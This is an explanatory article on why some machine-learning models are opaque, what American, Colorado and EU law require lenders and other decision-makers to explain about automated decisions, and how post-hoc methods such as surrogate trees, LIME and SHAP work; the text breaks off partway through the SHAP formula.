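# Explaining Opaque Models: Whether Accountability Requirements Can Be Met, and When a Simpler Model Helps

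## What makes a model impossible to follow?

An opaque model is a computer model so complex that no person can follow how it reaches its outputs, even when they can inspect every part of it. Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or a treatment. Laws and professional rules often require these institutions to give reasons for their decisions. An institution that relies on an opaque model can have every relevant file and still struggle to explain why it turned someone down.

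A model is a mathematical function that takes in information about a case, called features (income, say, or the number of late payments), and outputs a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from past cases with known outcomes, whereas in traditional programming a person writes them. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Developers choose a family of possible functions, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function step by step to reduce the average error on the training cases. The developers then test the result on cases they kept out of training. How easily a person can follow the finished function depends a great deal on which family the developers chose.

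### What a reader would have to inspect

Points-based scorecards are the easiest family of models to read. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, trained one on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It has five lines and predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years.

| Feature | Points |
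|---|---|
| Age 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of revolving credit limit in use (capped at 1.5, rounded to one decimal) | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any earlier payment 30 or more days late | +9 |

A second short table turns the total into a risk: 2.8% for totals up to 9, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% for 25 and above. A 45-year-old borrower with nine open accounts and no mortgage, who uses 60% of her credit limit and once paid late, has 6 + 1 + 9 = 16 points and a predicted risk of 26.8%. Without the late payment, she would have 7 points and a risk of 2.8%. Anyone who can add can check this, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes writers in medicine, criminal justice and finance who give that ease as the reason for using such scores. The medical writers concede that rounding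 to whole points makes the scores less precise than the underlying formula.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A tree for loans might start with whether the borrower has ever paid late and, if she has, then whether she uses more than half of her credit limit. A reader can check one case by following one path, but has to go through every path to know the whole model, and the number of paths can double with each level. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions needs at most 20 answers for any one case, yet it can have more than a million paths.

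A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, and a deep network has many layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function that works roughly like a threshold. The output then goes to neurons in the next layer. Even a small network with 100 input features, two layers of 100 neurons and one output has 20,100 weights, and the largest networks have many billions. A single prediction generally draws on weights throughout the network, so there is no short path to follow. A single weight also cannot be read as a statement about borrowers, as a line of the scorecard can.

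*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls the property that separates these cases simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The definition is ambiguous because "reasonable time" could limit either the calculation for one prediction or the size of the whole model, and a deep tree meets the first limit but not the second. What counts as reasonable is also a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks human capacity is limited enough to keep disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

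No type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable trees, meaning ones a person can work through step by step, therefore have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this by capping tree depth.

### Secrecy, opacity and nonintuitive rules

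People who say they cannot understand an automated decision may be complaining about different things. Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish these complaints in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*.

A secret model is one that its owner withholds. Sometimes the people it scores do not know that it exists, and sometimes they know of it but not how it works. Owners may cite trade secrecy, or the fear that applicants will "game" the model by changing whatever raises their score without becoming better risks. A bank manager could also keep his criteria to himself, so secrecy is not specific to machine learning. Lack of expertise is an equally old problem. Published source code is of little use to someone who cannot read code, but that person can in principle find someone who can. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where only the users do not know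 how the model works.

Opacity in the strict sense remains even for experts after a model has been disclosed. Selbst and Barocas prefer the word "inscrutable", by which they mean that a model's rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Stein and Raidl add that the designers of a neural network can watch every step of its training and may still not understand how it arrived at its weights. They distinguish this from not knowing which patterns in the world the finished network encodes. A refused applicant is asking about the finished network, though Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would help with both problems.

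A nonintuitive rule is one that people can read and apply but cannot make sense of. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas discuss, cites a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A hiring rule based on that finding could be public and very easy to apply, yet a rejected candidate would still not understand why the browser mattered. An executive at the company involved suggested that someone who installs a browser is an informed consumer who makes active choices. That may be true, but people can invent such explanations for a great many correlations, real or accidental, so finding one persuasive does not show that it is correct. Restricting models to causes would not guarantee rules that make sense either, because the causes of human behaviour can be as complicated and surprising as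 any correlation.

Removing one of these obstacles does not remove the others. If a lender publishes all the weights of its network, the model is no longer secret, but it is still opaque. Replacing the network with a five-line scorecard removes the opacity, but the lender can keep the scorecard secret, and one of the five lines may be the applicant's browser, which has no obvious connection to repaying a loan.

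People also confuse these obstacles with one another, which benefits whoever owns the model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that writers often overstate the importance of technical opacity. A company can disclose the characteristics of its training data, its main design choices and its error rates for different groups even if nobody can trace the model's calculations. "It's a black box" may be an honest answer when someone asks how the model weighed one applicant's file, but it doesn't justify disclosing nothing.

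### Where opacity comes from

The most obvious reason a model can be impossible to follow is its number of features. A reader can draw the relation between one feature and the output as a curve, and between two features and the output as a surface. With three or more features, the reader can't draw the relations this way and has to hold them in mind.

Following a scorecard of 500 lines is tedious but possible if each feature acts separately, because a patient reader can take one line at a time. That method fails when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In Chi and Birbil's scorecard, a late payment adds nine points whatever the borrower's age. In a model with interactions, it might count heavily against a borrower of 25 and hardly at all against one of 60, so a late payment would have no single effect that anyone could state. The number of possible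 interactions also grows much faster than the number of features. Five features form 10 pairs that might interact, while 500 form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three.

A model is also harder to follow when the relations between its features and its output are nonlinear. In a linear model, each additional unit of a feature changes the output by the same amount, so a reader who knows the effect of one step knows the effect of all of them. In a nonlinear model, the effect can vary from step to step, and the output can jump. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) prints a full scorecard in which a borrower loses ten points, going from −3 to −13, when revolving debt rises past 59.4% of the limit, but loses none when it rises from 30% to 59%. A reader can find such jumps in a printed scorecard, but nobody can list all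 the places in a large network where a small change in the input makes a big difference to the output.

Readers can cope with a good deal of nonlinearity as long as the relation is monotonic, meaning that more of the feature always pushes the output the same way. A real American credit-scoring system, which Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, described and Selbst and Barocas quote, broke even that expectation. It awarded points for time at the current address:

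| Time at address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again |

An applicant who had moved in five months earlier would have lost nine points by waiting until the seventh month, and could not have got back to 39 for about seven years. If the lender had told a refused applicant only that "length of residence" counted against her, she would naturally have decided to stay put and try again later, which for years might have been the wrong choice. This rule alone is not opaque, because it fits in four lines and a clerk could apply it, but it makes no obvious sense. Perhaps people who had just moved had also just passed a landlord's checks, but that is a guess, and the table of points neither supports nor refutes it. A model becomes opaque when it contains hundreds of relations as irregular as this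 one, many of them changing with the values of other features, and there is no table to look them up in.

The last source of difficulty is specific to models that learn their own features. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs starts from pixels, and its inner layers learn to respond to combinations of them. Some of these combinations have familiar names, such as the edge between an animal and its background, but others match no human concept. Selbst and Barocas considered this less of a worry for decisions such as those about credit, where experts usually design the features by hand. Their point is less reassuring if a lender feeds raw data to a deep network.

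Readers can also misinterpret a model whose variables have familiar names. Lipton points out that in a linear model predicting flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Readers of a five-line scorecard should be just as careful when interpreting the point it deducts for a mortgage.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice, where a competent person could trace the workings if there were fewer of them, from opacity in principle, where nobody can understand them. The number of weights and interactions in a model produces opacity in practice, and internal features that have no name are the best candidate for opacity in principle. The paper also claims that virtually all systems trained on large datasets have both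 kinds. This is too sweeping as a claim about how finished models work, because Chi and Birbil's scorecard was built from 150,000 records and is simple enough for a schoolchild to apply.

### Explaining afterwards, or building differently

There are two main responses to an opaque model. The first is to keep the model and use a separate method to describe its behaviour, which gives a post-hoc explanation. The institution keeps whatever accuracy the complex model offers, but Lipton warns that the explanation may sound plausible without matching what the model computes, especially when its makers have tuned it to satisfy the audience. The second is to build an interpretable model from the start, with fewer features or a more readable method. The model is then its own description, but it may not predict as well.

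Explanations of either kind can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's rules as a whole. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes the global kind as showing "how a trained model makes predictions" and which of its parts matter most. With a scorecard, the local explanation follows from the global one, since the borrower with 16 points can see that nine of them come from her late payment. With a deep network, an institution may be able to produce a local explanation but have no global one to support it. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output but may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

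### Who can demand an account, and of what

Which response is good enough depends on the explanation's purpose. Selbst and Barocas find three purposes in the literature. Some writers value explanation for its own sake, as a form of respect for a person who would otherwise be dealing with a faceless bureaucracy. Others want people to learn how to get a better result next time. A third group wants the grounds for decisions disclosed so that others can judge whether they are valid and fair.

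Different people want explanations for different purposes. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish the people a model makes decisions about, the general public and the model owner's competitors, and argue that each group has an interest in different information. A refused borrower who wants to reapply may need only a local explanation, as long as it is true and concerns something she can change. It will not help her find out whether the lender refuses women more often than men, because the reasons for one decision don't show how often the lender refuses each group. Finding that out requires examining outcomes across many applicants, which can be done without following the model.

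Someone who asks why time at an address should count for or against a borrower wants a justification of the rule as well as a description, and even a perfectly simulatable model provides only the description. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the missing part of the answer lies in the choices the model's developers faced, the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. An institution can record these for an opaque model as well as for a readable one.

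## What must a decision-maker explain by law?

Laws differ in what they require a decision-maker to explain. American credit law requires a lender to give the reasons for a particular refusal, while European data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of the system used to judge them. Selbst and Barocas call the credit duties outcome-based and the European ones logic-based. Credit law therefore requires a local explanation, and data protection law requires something closer to a global one, which may not be possible for an opaque model. Newer rules on artificial intelligence also require the company that builds a system to tell its customers enough to run it properly and catch its mistakes.

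### Reasons for one refusal

The oldest of these duties come from two American statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age, and requires creditors who turn down an applicant to state "specific reasons" in a document called an adverse action notice. Congress later added a similar requirement to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates the companies that compile credit reports. This requirement also covers other uses of credit information, such as hiring.

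Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The creditor can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. A sample form attached to the regulation offers 24 options, including "no credit file", "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Most creditors stick to the form because using it properly counts as compliance.

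This duty is limited, because the official commentary on Regulation B lets a creditor name a factor without describing "how or why" it hurt the applicant. Taylor's lender, which awarded erratic points for time at an address, could therefore have met its obligation by writing only "length of residence".

Congress wanted the notices to teach people how to improve their credit standing and to discourage discrimination. Selbst and Barocas think they serve the first purpose passably and the second badly. An applicant who is given the reason "unable to verify income" knows what to do next, while one who is given "length of employment" can mostly just wait. A lender that openly used race would have to lie in its notices, but one that used a known stand-in for race could list it honestly, and the applicant would see nothing wrong.

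Even when a model is perfectly readable, it can be hard to say which reasons are the principal ones. Taylor imagined a lender that adds up points for eight features, including the applicant's occupation, whether he rents or owns his home, and whether he has a telephone there. An applicant misses the pass mark by one point. A slightly better result on any of the eight would have got him the loan, so each is as much the reason for the refusal as any other. But the commentary advises that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful", and the Fair Credit Reporting Act now contains the same limit. Four features can be chosen from eight in 70 ways, so the lender could truthfully send the applicant any of 70 different lists.

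The commentary suggests ways to choose the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average among people who only just passed, and report the features where he falls furthest below it. Or it can compare him with the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons: a renter with a short work history might trail the people who barely passed mainly on work history, but trail the whole pool mainly on housing. So the "principal reasons" depend partly on a comparison that the lender picks and the applicant never sees. This happens even in a model that only adds up points. If features interact, they have no fixed points to compare, and the lender needs another method to work out how much each one contributed to the rejection.

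### Is complexity an excuse for an American lender?

Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The regulation's commentary requires lenders to give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender does not meet this requirement by guessing which factors its model used or by ticking the closest box on the sample form.

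The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now administers Regulation B, told creditors in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they may not rely on a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a later circular, 2023-03, the agency added that checking a box on the sample form does not protect a creditor whose real reasons are different or more specific.

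Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn through a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review, according to a passage quoted in the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, considered the documents still useful to people who sue lenders and published advice on how to cite them in court (NCLC, 2025).

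Withdrawing the circular did not change the law it interpreted, so lenders have the same duty to give accurate reasons as they did in 2022. But applicants have lost a plain official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give them and, for now, a federal regulator willing to act on it.

Some evidence suggests that the duty to give reasons affects which models lenders build. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that credit models seemed simpler than they could have been, with features obviously related to default, such as past payments. They thought the two statutes were the likely cause. They inferred this from what lenders did, and lenders may have had other motives for caution. But it is at least plausible that the duty steered the industry away from opaque models without banning them.

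### Colorado takes the duty beyond credit

A Colorado law extends the duty to explain to many decisions outside lending. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) became law on May 14, 2026 and replaced a broader 2024 AI act that never took effect. The new law covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services. It can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the system's score or recommendation significantly affects that decision.

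The duty falls mainly on the deployer, the business that uses the system. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data behind the decision. The person can ask for false data to be corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for a human to review the case, but has no right to correct the score or prediction itself.

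That disclosure provision does not mention reasons, which are left to the rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. The first full draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), dated August 11, would require deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately. If a reason was an inference about the person, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. For example, an employer that rejected someone because a system inferred her social class from her job history and address would have to tell her so. If the reason was a risk score, the person would be entitled to the score.

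The draft also addressed opacity. A deployer would break the law if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for that influence. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that, under such rules, they could not use a tool whose vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

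The draft's own examples require rather little, even though the requirement sounds like a ban on deep networks in hiring. It would be specific enough to tell someone that the outcome rested on her "credit score and length of employment", or even on "health condition information". These phrases name the inputs but not how the system used them. A deployer with an opaque model could comply if some method reliably identified the inputs that mattered most in each case. The draft leaves open the technical question of whether any method does this.

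Under the August draft, a lender that already sends a federal adverse action notice doesn't have to write a second set of reasons, as long as it adds the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The stricter language would therefore matter most for employers, landlords and insurers, and for lenders' decisions that federal notices don't cover. The draft's example of such a decision is a bank using an automated system to send a customer's card debt to collections.

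The department issued a revised draft on October 6, and the final wording was still open when comments closed later that month. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The text gives this objection some support on the reasons requirement, since the legislature wrote "role" and the draft adds "principal reason(s)". But the legislature also instructed the attorney general to clarify the disclosures so that consumers get "meaningful and understandable information". That favours the department, because it is hard to see how a notice could be meaningful if it left out why the decision went against the person.

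The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date in *A view from DC* (2026). California's rules on automated decisions also start on January 1.

Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue over a vague notice. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to correct a fixable violation. According to Crenshaw, the department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The act exempts most health-care providers and insurers that meet other requirements, and it does not apply to medical devices under federal oversight,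 so it will give little help to a Colorado patient who wants to know why a diagnostic model flagged her scan.

### The logic of the system

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles anyone subject to such a decision to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation responsible.

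Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR's requirement to disclose "the logic involved" in an automated decision amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. "The logic involved" could mean a general description of the system, which a bank could write before anyone applied and give to every applicant.

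Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that it does. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave derived the right from the right to contest a decision, which they said presupposes an explanation. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that "meaningful information about the logic" has to be an explanation of some kind, whatever it is called. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would help people much even if it existed. The argument from contesting a decision is the strongest of these, because it rests on a binding article rather than the preamble, and people can't usefully dispute a refusal without knowing the reason for it.

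The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the dispute on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a phone contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells such assessments.

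CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment of her. The company refused to disclose more than it already had, citing trade secrecy. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which could hardly have been the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

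An Austrian court found against the company in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores under the same rule from the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law requires.

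The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. It based this on the provision's wording, context and purpose. People need the information to express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, easily accessible and intelligible form.

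The Court concluded from the same purpose that disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible to the person who asked. A bank could not comply, for example, by sending all the weights of its network to a customer it had refused. The Court also said that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

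The Court did not adopt the expert's list either. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a much simpler explanation that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changed inputs would have altered the decision. Such explanations suit the owner of an opaque model well, because anyone can produce one by running the model again with different inputs, without understanding how it works. But the Court left the decision to the national judge, and it also wanted people to be able to understand which of their data the system had used.

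Taken literally, the words "actually applied" rule out an account that sounds sensible but does not match what the system did. Dun & Bradstreet had given such an account, and the Court held that it must explain the gap between the good score it had reported and the assessment that led to the refusal. The same words should also exclude a post-hoc explanation that misstates how the model reached its result, even when the company believes it.

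A person can usually judge whether an explanation is intelligible, but checking whether it is true may require the formula, the inputs and other people's scores, which is roughly what the expert asked for. Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes this information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore never see the evidence herself. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a business secret, so a secret model gets no automatic exemption.

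In 2018, Selbst and Barocas read the GDPR as requiring an explanation of the model in general rather than of a particular outcome. After this judgment, the duty covers both. That solves Taylor's problem of the applicant who fell one point short, because a lender could tell him that it scored eight features and that one more point on any of them would have been enough. Selbst and Barocas had suggested the same explanation, which works because the system is simple enough to describe in a sentence.

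Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to escape the duty by having an employee sign off each result. The Court had narrowed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, where it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. That is why the duty could reach Dun & Bradstreet, which had not refused CK anything. But a decision probably still falls outside Article 22 if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence.

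EU law goes further for consumer loans. Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a human also took part. The consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment from the creditor, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask for a review. Member states must apply these rules through their own laws from November 20, 2026. The directive contains no exception for complex models. European borrowers therefore have a broader right to an explanation than American borrowers, who get a list of factors but no account of the logic.

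### Information for the people who run the system

An institution that uses a model sees thousands of decisions, not just the one that a refused applicant sees, and it often bought the model from someone else. Some laws therefore require the developer to explain the system to the institution.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets transparency and human oversight requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. Article 13 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to make its operation transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information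 that helps explain an output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

None of this requires anyone to be able to trace the model's calculations. Interpreting an output can mean knowing that a score of 70 corresponds to a certain rate of default, and that the score is unreliable for people under 21. A deployer could know both without being able to follow how the network produced the score. Article 14 mentions the available interpretation tools as something to take into account, which suggests that legislators expected people to supervise some systems using post-hoc methods. Complexity does not excuse a provider from these articles, but the words "sufficiently" and "where applicable" give the provider considerable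 latitude in how to comply.

Article 86 of the same act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, though the decision need not be fully automated. The decision must also seriously affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will matter more to job applicants whose files a person also read than to borrowers covered by the consumer credit directive.

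These provisions were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 13 and 14 are among those duties, so they will apply to uses in credit, hiring and benefits from December 2027. It is less certain that the delay covers Article 86, which is in a separate chapter, in a section on remedies. In practice, the right in Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, and a claimant would struggle to enforce it before the high-risk rules apply. Until then, people in the EU have to rely on the GDPR and the consumer credit directive.

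Colorado's act has its own version of the developer's duty, which starts in January 2027. Developers must tell each deployer the system's intended uses, the categories of its training data, and its known limitations, and must provide instructions for using it and for human review, according to the act's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The August draft of the rules added instructions, "as appropriate", for working out the main factors behind a specific output. These instructions link the two levels of explanation in practice, since an employer can only give a rejected applicant reasons that its vendor has made it possible to find.

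The act's promise of "meaningful human review" raises the same issue. The version that the Colorado General Assembly first considered required the reviewer to have the authority to overturn the decision, to look at the primary evidence, and not to simply defer to the system. The reviewer also had to know the principal factors behind the system's output, but the developer did not have to disclose source code or model weights. This division is sensible because the weights would not help the reviewer, whereas a false list of principal factors could badly mislead her.

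### Does any law ban opaque models?

None of these laws prohibits opaque models outright. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest in form, but it concerns decisions made without human involvement, whether they come from a five-line scorecard or a deep network. The other duties allow a lender or employer to use any model, provided that it can give the explanation the law requires. Mathematical difficulty does not excuse a failure to explain. The withdrawn CFPB circular and Colorado's August draft stated this explicitly, but much the same follows from Regulation B and the judgment in CK's case.

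| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What they must provide | Is complexity an excuse? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor to refused applicant | Specific, accurate principal reasons, usually no more than four | No exception in the text; the circular that ruled it out is withdrawn | In force |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189, disclosure to consumers | Deployer to the person affected | The decision and the system's role; principal reasons under the August draft rules | No, under the August draft | Starts January 1, 2027; final wording of the rules open when comments closed |
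| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Organisation responsible for the data to the person affected | Intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and of the result | No, as the Court of Justice held | In force |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Creditor to consumer | Explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing | No exception in the text | National rules due to apply from November 20, 2026 |
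| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No exception in the text | Unclear whether the postponement covers it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer | Information and design that let people interpret, oversee and override the system | No, but the standard is flexible | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for credit, hiring and benefits |
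| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189, documentation | Developer to deployer | Intended uses, training data categories, limitations, instructions for review | No general exception; trade secrets protected | Starts January 1, 2027 |

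## Can a decision be explained without simplifying the model?

A lender that wants to keep an opaque model can study it from the outside by feeding in cases, recording the scores, and looking for a pattern short enough to put in a letter. The best-known post-hoc methods all work this way, so they don't need access to the model's weights. They differ in which cases they feed in and what they report.

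In a small example, Model A scores loan applicants on income and debt, and a higher score is better.

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. The applicant who wants an explanation has a low income and high debt. Model A is simple enough to understand without help, so a reader can check every explanation against the model itself.

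### A simple copy of the whole model

A global surrogate is a readable model, usually a small decision tree, that imitates an opaque one. The lender runs the opaque model on many cases and trains the tree to predict the model's outputs rather than what the borrowers did. The lender then measures fidelity, the share of new cases on which the tree and the model agree. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) evaluates its trees by fidelity rather than accuracy, because a tree that predicted defaults better than the model did would describe the model poorly.

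A simplified model can have high fidelity and still explain little. Model A refuses three of the four kinds of applicant, so a "tree" that refuses everyone agrees with it 75% of the time but doesn't show how Model A uses income or debt.

A tree can also fit the sample it learned from and fail on other cases. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reduces this problem by generating new cases and running the opaque model on them while the tree grows. Its 31-node trees matched the original models substantially better than two other kinds of readable rules did. It also measured whether repeated extractions produce similar trees, which matters to a lender that wants its explanation of the same model to stay consistent from year to year.

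Some models can be converted into another form without changing their predictions. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a program can convert any such forest into a single tree that behaves identically, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. Just checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

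### Numbers for each feature

A refused applicant usually cares about her own case, and for that a lender can use a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The program makes several thousand altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the opaque model on each. It gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file. Then it fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

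L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs on the altered copies, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The choice of π can change the answer greatly. If the weights fall off very steeply, LIME gives each feature of model A a coefficient of about 0.2, because a single improvement takes the applicant from 0.1 to 0.3. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, each coefficient is 0.4. Each number is correct for its own neighbourhood size, but LIME has no principled rule for choosing that size. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, "there may not be a faithful explanation" of this linear kind.

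LIME is good at exposing a model's reliance on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the accuracy figure.

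Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's free choices with a formula from game theory, and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the features are the team, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. Feature i receives

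φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

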